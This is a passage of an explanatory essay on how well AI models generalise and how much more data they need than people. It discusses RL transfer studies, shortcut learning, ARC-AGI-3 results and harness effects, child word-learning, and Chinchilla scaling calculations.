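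Results for agents are also mixed. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most agents trained in one simulated environment also improved in others. But training on BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, cut the score on the shopping task WebShop from 28.59 to 10.25. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that RL often lowered performance in unfamiliar environments, but that training in environments that demanded more planning tended to do less harm.

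### Games and customer support

Games offer clear rewards and endless practice, so several groups have trained models on them to improve performance on other tasks. *GlyphBench* (2026) compared RL on a collection of games with RL on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, the model trained on games was best at algebra and graphs, and the one trained on mathematics was best at geometry. Because the mathematics and programming sets were so small, this doesn't show that games are better than full-scale training in either subject. *Stratagem* (2026) also reports gains in mathematics and code from training on games, with rewards both for winning and for reasoning that looked general.

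Duffy (2026), chief executive of the company Good Start Labs, writes in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game* that the company trained Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, a strategy game based on negotiation. He reports that the model improved by more than 10 per cent on other games and did better on tests of customer support and industrial maintenance. The claim is plausible, because Diplomacy and customer support both require keeping track of shifting goals, but no independent test has confirmed it. A convincing test would also train a second copy of the model for just as long on something unrelated, because RL on almost anything can improve how a model formats its answers.

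### Transfer or coverage?

A model that can draft contracts, debug code and explain physics may have transferred skills from one subject to another, or it may just have been trained on all three. To find out which, researchers have to keep a skill out of the training data and then test the model on it.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights and then trained it by RL on logic puzzles, with no mathematics in either stage. The share of hard olympiad problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 per cent. The puzzles clearly helped, but pretraining almost certainly included plenty of mathematics, and the puzzles may have made that knowledge easier to use. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), RL on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. If such different training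 produces similar gains, pretraining probably supplied most of the ability. Yang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the gains in mathematics, and suspect that logic and puzzles were rare in pretraining, but they did not examine the pretraining data.

Controlling the pretraining data gives clearer evidence. Hernandez and colleagues pretrained models on text and found that, before any fine-tuning, the larger ones predicted Python as well as if they had also trained on Python equal to 0.3 per cent of that text. Stray code on web pages could have explained this, so the researchers added 0.3 per cent of Python to the pretraining data. If stray code had been the whole explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It increased by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from text.

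That conclusion is a little too strong. The added Python was worth 3.5 times its own length. If stray code in the original text was worth as much per character, it could have produced the original effect while making up less than 0.1 per cent of the text. Even then, the surrounding text would have more than tripled the value of each character of code, which is a form of transfer.

The scaling law suggests that pretraining supplies a smaller share of the effective data as the amount of Python grows. For a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hernandez and colleagues estimate that pretraining on text would help as much as about 370 million extra characters of Python. Their Python collection had 22 billion characters, about 60 times as many. Pretraining that included other programming languages would help as much as 4.1 billion extra characters, less than a fifth of the collection.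 They call these estimates speculative because the models they trained were about a hundred times smaller. In the earlier example with only 300,000 characters of Python, transfer supplied more than 99 per cent of the effective data.

So coverage probably explains most of what today's models can do in subjects with plenty of training text, such as popular programming languages and school mathematics. Transfer probably matters most where examples are scarce, as with a company's private software. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a leading model. To measure this for one skill, a developer would have to remove everything related to that skill from the pretraining data, pay for a second pretraining run, and count how many examples the new model needed to match the original.

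## Why do models that pass hard exams fail on unfamiliar problems?

Where examples are scarce, a model has to extend a rule it learned from more familiar cases, and more than one rule may fit those cases. Suppose a developer trains a network to recognise cows using photographs in which every cow is standing on grass. The network could learn to look for the animal or for the grass, and either rule would get every training photograph right. Looking for the grass is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails when new data differ from it (distribution shift), such as a photograph of a cow on a beach.

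The rule a network learns depends partly on which signal is stronger. Suppose a network outputs *w*₁ × shape + *w*₂ × grass and is trained to output 1 for photographs of cows and 0 for the rest. In every cow photograph, the shape signal is 1 and the grass signal is 3, because grass fills more of the picture. In the other photographs, both are 0. Any weights where *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at zero, *w*₂ grows three times as fast as *w*₁, and training ends with *w*₁ = 0.1 and *w*₂ = 0.3. The network then gives a cow on a beach a score of 0.1 and an empty grassy field a score of 0.9.

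Testing on more photographs from the same collection would not reveal the problem. Adding one photograph of a cow on sand to the training data would fix it, because only the weights (1, 0) would then fit. But the developer would have to know that such a photograph was missing. An exam can mislead in the same way if its questions resemble the ones a model trained on.

### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also covered tides and falling objects. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

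Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data.

Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

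*m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that already relied on this law should need few examples. After training on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, speeds and positions led to Newton's law every time.

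That comparison was not quite fair. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star, so a planet's positions reveal little about its mass. The transformer may have lacked that mass, which it needed regardless of what it had learned about gravity.

A second test, on the board game Othello, avoids this problem because the moves so far determine the board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, and each network's top prediction for the next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. They then gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks on a few labels. A network that kept track of the board would give the same answer for any two sequences of moves that led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while one not trained on the games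 scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Training improved the other four kinds of network on the first measure but made them worse on the second.

The models seem to fail because they rely on a shortcut. A network can predict a legal move by tracking only which moves are legal, and two different boards can allow the same ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right set of legal moves.

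This isn't true of every network. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network recovered Newton's law from orbital data after researchers modified its design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up by studying which built-in assumptions help a transformer find the law.

### A children's game that self-play did not master

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy has been public since 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing. Otherwise, that player can win with a move that makes every count even. Here are heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

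| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The only winning move is to take 7 counters from the last heap, which leaves 2 (0010 in binary) and makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a Nim player modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. One part of its network suggests moves and another estimates who is winning. A search program uses both to look ahead, and the search results and game outcomes become new training data. In the position above, the trained network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to a losing move, taking 8 counters from the last heap. After more than 4 million simulations, the search had still not settled on the winning move,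 although this version of the game has only 3,840 possible positions.

The system got worse as Zhou and Riis added heaps:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy at judging who is winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% (chance) |

With seven heaps, its suggested moves were also barely better than random, but its rating against earlier versions of itself rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion from an expert. A champion wins from the usual starting position and can steer games towards positions it knows, while an expert finds the best move in any position.

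Nim is hard for neural networks to learn because playing it well requires telling odd from even. If some of the counters are covered, the rest give no clue to who is winning, whereas half a chessboard usually gives some idea. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, but in Nim a partly correct rule barely improves play.

Two control experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables on the five-heap game, the system found the best move about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which made taking one counter at a time the best strategy. The system learned this within ten rounds. But the new strategy is simpler in every way, so the second control doesn't show that odd and even numbers were the only obstacle. Zhou and Riis used a small network and do not claim that systems like AlphaZero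 could never master Nim.

Larger systems have similar blind spots. Leela Chess Zero, a powerful open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after searching more than a million positions. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), which announced the Nim study's publication in the journal *Machine Learning*, Riis warns that strong performance does not prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

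### Sutskever's two students

Both experiments used networks trained on one narrow subject. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, made a broader claim in November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that leading models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Sutskever was puzzled that models did very well on hard tests but had much less economic impact than their scores suggested. A model might fix one bug in a program by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He suspects that companies base reinforcement learning tasks on the tests they want their models to do well on, and he thinks too little of what models learn from those tasks carries over to real work.

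Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, though he said models get even more practice. He and Patel agreed that a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, would probably have the better career.

He considered whether evolution could explain people's advantage. He thought it might for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning. That doesn't quite follow, because evolution may have given people general abilities that programming draws on, such as planning and keeping track of objects.

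The best reply to Sutskever is that, although narrow practice transfers poorly, a model with enough varied practice could learn how to explore and test ideas in general, and would then need little experience of any new problem. Patel raised the first part of this argument in the interview when he suggested training on a wider range of tasks. Researchers can test it by giving people and models the same unfamiliar problems and measuring how much experience each needs.

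### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series comes close to such a test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The best 2025 competition entry on ARC-AGI-2, which had to run on limited computing power, scored 24 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

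ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then use what they learned on one level to solve the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games leave out the cultural knowledge models usually rely on. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and people solved every game.

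The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human baseline / player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. At launch, the baseline was the action count of the second-best of ten first-time players. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it is now close to the median, and a model can score up to 115 per cent on a level but no more than 100 per cent on a whole game.

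These scores are easy to misread because extra actions lower them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. Someone who finished every level but took 44 per cent more actions than the baseline would get about the same score.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent in ARC Prize's revised figures. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows the model each game state and carries out its moves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own context management. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting both Astra scores in late October.

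### Better memory

Memory tools explain part of the rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and with compaction instead of dropping old messages. The score nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

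In September ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on unpublished games. The table combines OpenAI's results for Sol with those from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Games | Standard harness (%) | With OpenAI's memory features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Unpublished | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to "none" | Unpublished | 35.2 | 96.7 |

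TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with the memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort on the standard harness.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the memory features arguably make the comparison between models and people fairer. François Chollet, who created the series, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). In an earlier test with a harness written by hand for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one (The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*).

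Memory tools cannot explain the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent, because all those models used the standard harness. Newer models may keep better notes, but that is a skill of the model and depends on having understood the game. Astra, for example, recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it played.

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, later reported that Opus 5 completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 and scored 99.95 per cent with the company's harness. If this self-reported result holds up on unpublished games, Opus 5's low official score was mostly due to memory problems, and the benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they have good memory tools.

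### Practice on similar puzzles

ARC Prize keeps its test games private to prevent companies from training on the answers (Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*), but companies can still build thousands of similar games to train on. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the model's gains (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*).

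The same article describes results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two other models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on the genre.

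Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that a setback on one unusual game could be isolated, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on similar puzzles therefore probably explains some of Opus 5's improvement on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has published comparable Witness results for Astra.

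### Broader generalisation

The evidence for better generalisation is strongest for Astra. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. On average it used about half as many. Once a leading model understood a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they could finish a game. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Kamradt called Astra a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments.

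It was efficient in actions but not in cost. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, which is $139 a game if it covered all 135 games and more if it covered fewer. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Sutskever's claim therefore no longer holds for short puzzle games, if generalisation means learning a new game in few moves. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates that with learning efficiency, but counting moves leaves out any practice before the game. ARC Prize did not select its testers for experience with puzzles, while OpenAI has not revealed how many puzzle games Astra practised on during training. Astra could still be like the student with 10,000 hours of practice. Its result is also weak evidence of how it would handle messier problems, because the rules in ARC-AGI-3 never involve chance and every game has a fixed goal.

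### How to tell the explanations apart

To measure the effect of memory, ARC Prize could run every leading model since March on the same unpublished games with both harnesses. If Opus 4.6 scored close to Astra once it could keep its reasoning, better memory tools would be enough to explain most of the rise. If it still scored near zero, the models themselves must have improved.

To separate practice from generalisation, researchers need games that resemble the ARC format to different degrees, written after the models finished training. Some could use the same grids with new rules, and others could be played in words or involve chance. People would play them all to show how much harder the unusual ones are. If a model's lead over its predecessor disappears as the games get less familiar, the lead probably came from practice on similar puzzles.

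Epoch AI's card-based board game is unfamiliar to models, yet leading models began to improve at it with practice between July and October. This suggests that at least some of the progress is general, although better note-keeping may also have helped.

A developer could get a more direct answer by training two copies of a model, one with interactive puzzles and one without, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3. If the copy trained without puzzles did nearly as well, its ability must have come from other training. Outsiders cannot run this experiment because they lack the training data and computing power.

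## How much more data do machines need than people, and why?

Leading models can now learn a short puzzle game in about as few moves as a person, but they have already trained on far more text than anyone could read. Children encounter roughly 10 million to 100 million words in early development, while many current language models train on 1 trillion to 10 trillion, according to Feng and Frank in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). That is 10,000 to 1 million times as many. Someone who read 200 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 285,000 years to read 10 trillion words.

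### Words, games and miles

Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, continues the count to adulthood in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). At 2,000 words an hour, a person hears or reads about 200 million words by then. Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the gap close to a millionfold. That is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens, but the gap is about 100,000-fold for one trained on 20 trillion.

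Games show a similar gap. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's top league, began by imitating about 18 years' worth of human games. Samuel Knoche estimated in a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that it then played against itself for the equivalent of about 13,300 years, based on the reported speed and length of its training.

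A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By mid-2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion with its supervised system. Patel argues that even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. At an average of 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles would take about 3,600 times as many hours as the teenager has been awake, but Waymo's would take only about 70 times as many. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and a company might not train on every real mile, so the ratio depends heavily on what counts as data.

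Machines and people also end up with different knowledge. Even a weak language model from 2024 knows about far more subjects than any person, as the essayist Gwern points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. Some of the extra trillions of words go toward learning those additional subjects. A fair test would compare how much data each learner needs to learn the same thing.

### Children speed up

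Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, made such a comparison for vocabulary. He analysed checklists on which parents had marked the words their children could say. The data covered 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. His model of their progress amounts to

odds of saying a word = *c* × (age / 18 months)^κ

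where *c* depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age, so every month of listening counts equally. If κ is larger, later months count for more. Suppose that a child has a 9 per cent chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months. By 24 months, the chance would be 12 per cent with a κ of 1 and 70 per cent with a κ of 11. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five sets of data.

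He then trained small GPT-2 language models on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about each word fell as the data grew, and found that the equivalent of κ was around 1. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, and that share did not increase.

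Frank suggests two kinds of cause: children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they use the language they already know to work out new words. He doubts that the order of the input matters much, because parents don't usually match their speech closely to a child's level, and giving language models easier text first has not made them learn better.

The result rests on parents' reports and a statistical fit, and a high κ could have another cause. If a word takes a fairly fixed number of exposures to learn, similar children will start saying it at about the same age, so the odds that a child says it will rise steeply around then even though each exposure counts the same. The models were also small. A large pretrained model can use a word like *schmister* after reading one definition, so it too has become a faster learner, at least in context. But Frank notes that this ability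 typically emerges only after training on vastly more data than a child receives.

### What people already know

Adults bring years of experience to a new task, as the argument over the Atari game Frostbite showed. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this experience helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, fetches a key and opens a door. They then made versions that looked different but kept the same layout and shortest route, and one version in which the ladders worked differently. Each version had 120 new players, who were not told the goal.

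| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 |
| Background is misleading and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
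| All the visual cues are hidden | 20 |

In the last version, players died an average of 40 times, up from 3.3, and moved around almost at random. Dubey and colleagues raised the pay because so many players gave up before finishing, so 20 minutes may understate the difficulty. General expectations mattered more than specific ones. Players lost more time when they couldn't pick out objects, or assume that similar-looking things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key.

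This supports the claim that people's speed depends on what they already know, but removing familiar graphics doesn't close the gap with machines. The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning systems of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine on a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it with familiar graphics and 6,500 without. A reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million either way, so people's advantage fell from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left, and nobody can remove all of an adult's knowledge to see how much of the advantage would remain.

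Some of what people know could come from evolution, in which case counting only the data from one lifetime would be an undercount. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can be one of four letters, so it holds at most 0.75 GB. A model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10,000 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Evolution could still have supplied good rules for learning, or inborn rewards such as curiosity, which need much less space.

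Patel also argues that prior knowledge cannot explain why models need so much data after pretraining. He says an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill. In RL, a model may attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would try it once or twice.

Knoche, by contrast, points out that a pretrained model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, or pick up a new notation from one example. The two observations can both be true, because Patel's is about changing the weights and Knoche's is about learning in context. Patel doesn't measure how many examples a skill requires, and companies may buy more than the minimum to make their products reliable.

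### Sight, sound and touch

Children learn words while looking at and handling the things the words refer to, so counting only words leaves out most of their experience. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. Knoche reworked the estimate using about 10 bits per second for each optic nerve fibre instead of LeCun's 10 bytes, and allowed for the overlap between the two eyes and for larger text collections. He calculates that by age 12 the eyes have sent about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. He thinks the other senses could double the total.

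Gwern considers such totals meaningless because most of what we see is redundant. Someone who stares at a computer screen for an hour receives billions of bits but learns little from most of them. Patel converts a childhood's sensory input into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far below Knoche's figure. By Patel's count, a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens still gets at least 100 times more data than the child.

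Blind and deafblind people provide a better test than either conversion. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes believes that sight supplies more than 99 per cent of sensory data, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are generally as intelligent and competent as others. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people. If Byrnes's figure is right, the quantity of sensory data explains very little. But he says he did not check the figure and that the method of calculation is controversial. If the other senses together supply as much data as sight, as Knoche's doubling implies, a blind person loses only half of the total.

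The reply also leaves open whether some physical experience is necessary. Blind people can still handle objects and move around, which a text-only model can't do. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts of speech recorded in 20 homes. One model trained on all 2.8 million tokens picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it did no better than chance on questions of basic world knowledge. Models trained on larger amounts of artificial dialogue improved more on meaning and world knowledge. One plausible reason is that a parent who says "put it there" leaves a lot unsaid because the child can see it. The transcripts also contained less speech than many children hear in a year.

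The variety of training data could matter more than its volume. In the exchange *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), the commentator Lampinen emphasises that internet text is less diverse than the data children learn from. Feng and Frank tested one narrow kind of variety by training models on 100,000 words from 1, 3, 10 or 18 children's homes. Models trained on more homes were better at predicting speech from all of them, but not clearly better at grammar.

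Children can also choose what to explore and ask about what they don't understand, which could in theory let them learn from much less data. Gwern is sceptical because children will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. That behaviour may look wasteful, but it doesn't show that asking questions is an inefficient way to learn.

### The size of the brain

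A larger network generally learns more from each token, and the brain is very large. Estimates of its synapses, the connections between neurons, run from 100 trillion to 150 trillion, compared with perhaps 5 trillion to 10 trillion weights in the largest models. Nobody knows how many weights a synapse is worth. A formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a DeepMind model from 2022, gives an idea of how much data extra size could save:

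loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that remains however large both become. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit was poor because the fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

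Chinchilla itself had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values, the size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, which add up to 0.1567. In an infinitely large model the size term would vanish, so the data term could rise to 0.1567 without changing the loss. The data needed would then be

*D* = (2085.43 / 0.1567)^(1 / 0.3658) ≈ 190 billion tokens

Even 190 billion tokens, about 7.4 times less than 1.4 trillion, is hundreds of times more language than a person encounters by adulthood. A model with 150 trillion weights would already need 6.7 times less data, so making it larger than the brain would barely reduce the data it needs any further.

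Small errors in the constants would not change this much. If a developer divides a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the best way, the formula gives the same saving at every scale:

saving = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is 7.1 with the refitted constants and 8.5 with the original ones, close to the factor of about 10 that Patel quotes. Lowering both refitted exponents by two standard errors raises the refitted figure only to about 9. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the original paper was ambiguous about how many weights each model had, by up to 15.2 per cent, but that using different counts did not meaningfully change the fit.

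The saving is larger for models that are small relative to their training data, as many commercial models are. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would cut the data needed by a factor of about 166, to 90 billion tokens, so even here size explains only part of the gap between machines and people.

All these figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The models in the fit had at most about 16 billion weights and were trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, and no experiment can test an infinite one. The formula also worked badly for five runs with very few tokens per weight, as the huge models considered here would have. Those runs had unusually high losses, and Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of the main fit. If that pattern held, a huge model trained in the ordinary way would save less data than the formula predicts. Gwern speculates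 that very large networks trained at high learning rates on small, varied datasets could generalise much better, but that is a different training method, which nobody has tested at this scale.

The formula also holds the loss constant, which is a problem because people don't learn to predict text as models do. According to Gwern, even GPT-2 predicted the next token better than people can. A person therefore reaches a useful understanding of language at a loss that would be poor for a model. The calculation shows how much less data a larger model would need to predict text equally well, but it may not show how much a model would need to understand as much as a person.

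### The dispute over fair comparison

Knoche argued in a post that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. These compare an adult with years of experience to a network with random weights, a child who can see to a text-only model, and a brain to a network small enough to fit in a car. He expects familiar methods, including larger models, planning with a learned world model, and getting more out of the same text, to close most of the remaining gap, though usually by using more computing. Gwern, who rejects most of the usual explanations for the gap, notes that networks seem to learn about as fast as people or animals in some narrow tests, including one that compared a network's vision with that of chicks raised in virtual reality.

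Patel drew the opposite conclusion in the same month. He rejected evolution, the senses and size as explanations, and argued that people are on a different scaling curve from machines.

Byrnes replied to Knoche in the comments, agreeing that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of practice with Waymo's entire training data. He proposed a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, including videos and books, and then practise in real cars for 30 hours with minimal instruction. He argued that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he said, somebody would already have used it, because this would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

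Knoche replied that he had been criticising a more naive version of the argument, and accepted that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning a world model that transfers to new situations. He gave a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, an existing system that plans with a learned model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is less total experience than a teenager has had, but all of it would be driving. If he meant continuous driving, it would be about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the teenager's practice. Even if he is right, such a result would not meet Byrnes's challenge, which is about how well general experience transfers to a new skill.

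Knoche also blamed the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at half a byte each, while the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. In a formula like Chinchilla's, more miles of driving data can't remove the error caused by a network's small size. Byrnes had already rejected this explanation for why nobody has built his learner. A company could also run a much larger network in a data centre and test it in a driving simulator, so the size of the car's computer doesn't prevent the experiment.

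The two also disagree about how much computing human-level AI will need. Byrnes has guessed that a single consumer gaming processor could train it from scratch, while Knoche thinks training would take at least 1,000 times as much computing. Byrnes says he bases his guess mainly on how much computing the brain seems to do, so closing the data gap would not settle that disagreement.

Byrnes's driving test has not been run, and its outcome would depend on the 18 years of material as well as on the algorithm. A smaller version would be easier to interpret. Researchers could train one network on broad video, text and games with all driving removed, train a second from scratch, and count how many hours of simulated driving each needed to match a new human driver. If the first needed only dozens of hours, prior experience would explain most of the gap in driving. If it still needed thousands, Byrnes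 would have good evidence that the learning algorithm is responsible for the gap, although critics could reasonably ask for a test with a larger network first.

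## How can a language model learn more from the same text?

Developers could narrow the gap between machines and people by making models learn more from each text, but for years they had little reason to try. Training on a repeated sentence takes as much computation as training on a new one, and the model usually learns less. A company with plenty of web text and a limited number of processors therefore did best by adding new text.

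Developers also used extra text to make small, cheap models more capable. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that some developers use 2,000 tokens per weight, a hundred times the recommended ratio under the Chinchilla formula.

### The supply of text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer with four times the computing should roughly double both the model's size and its training data. Demand for text would double every year while the supply barely grew. At those rates, a stock of text ten times the size of today's training sets would last about three and a half years, and doubling that stock would add only one more year.

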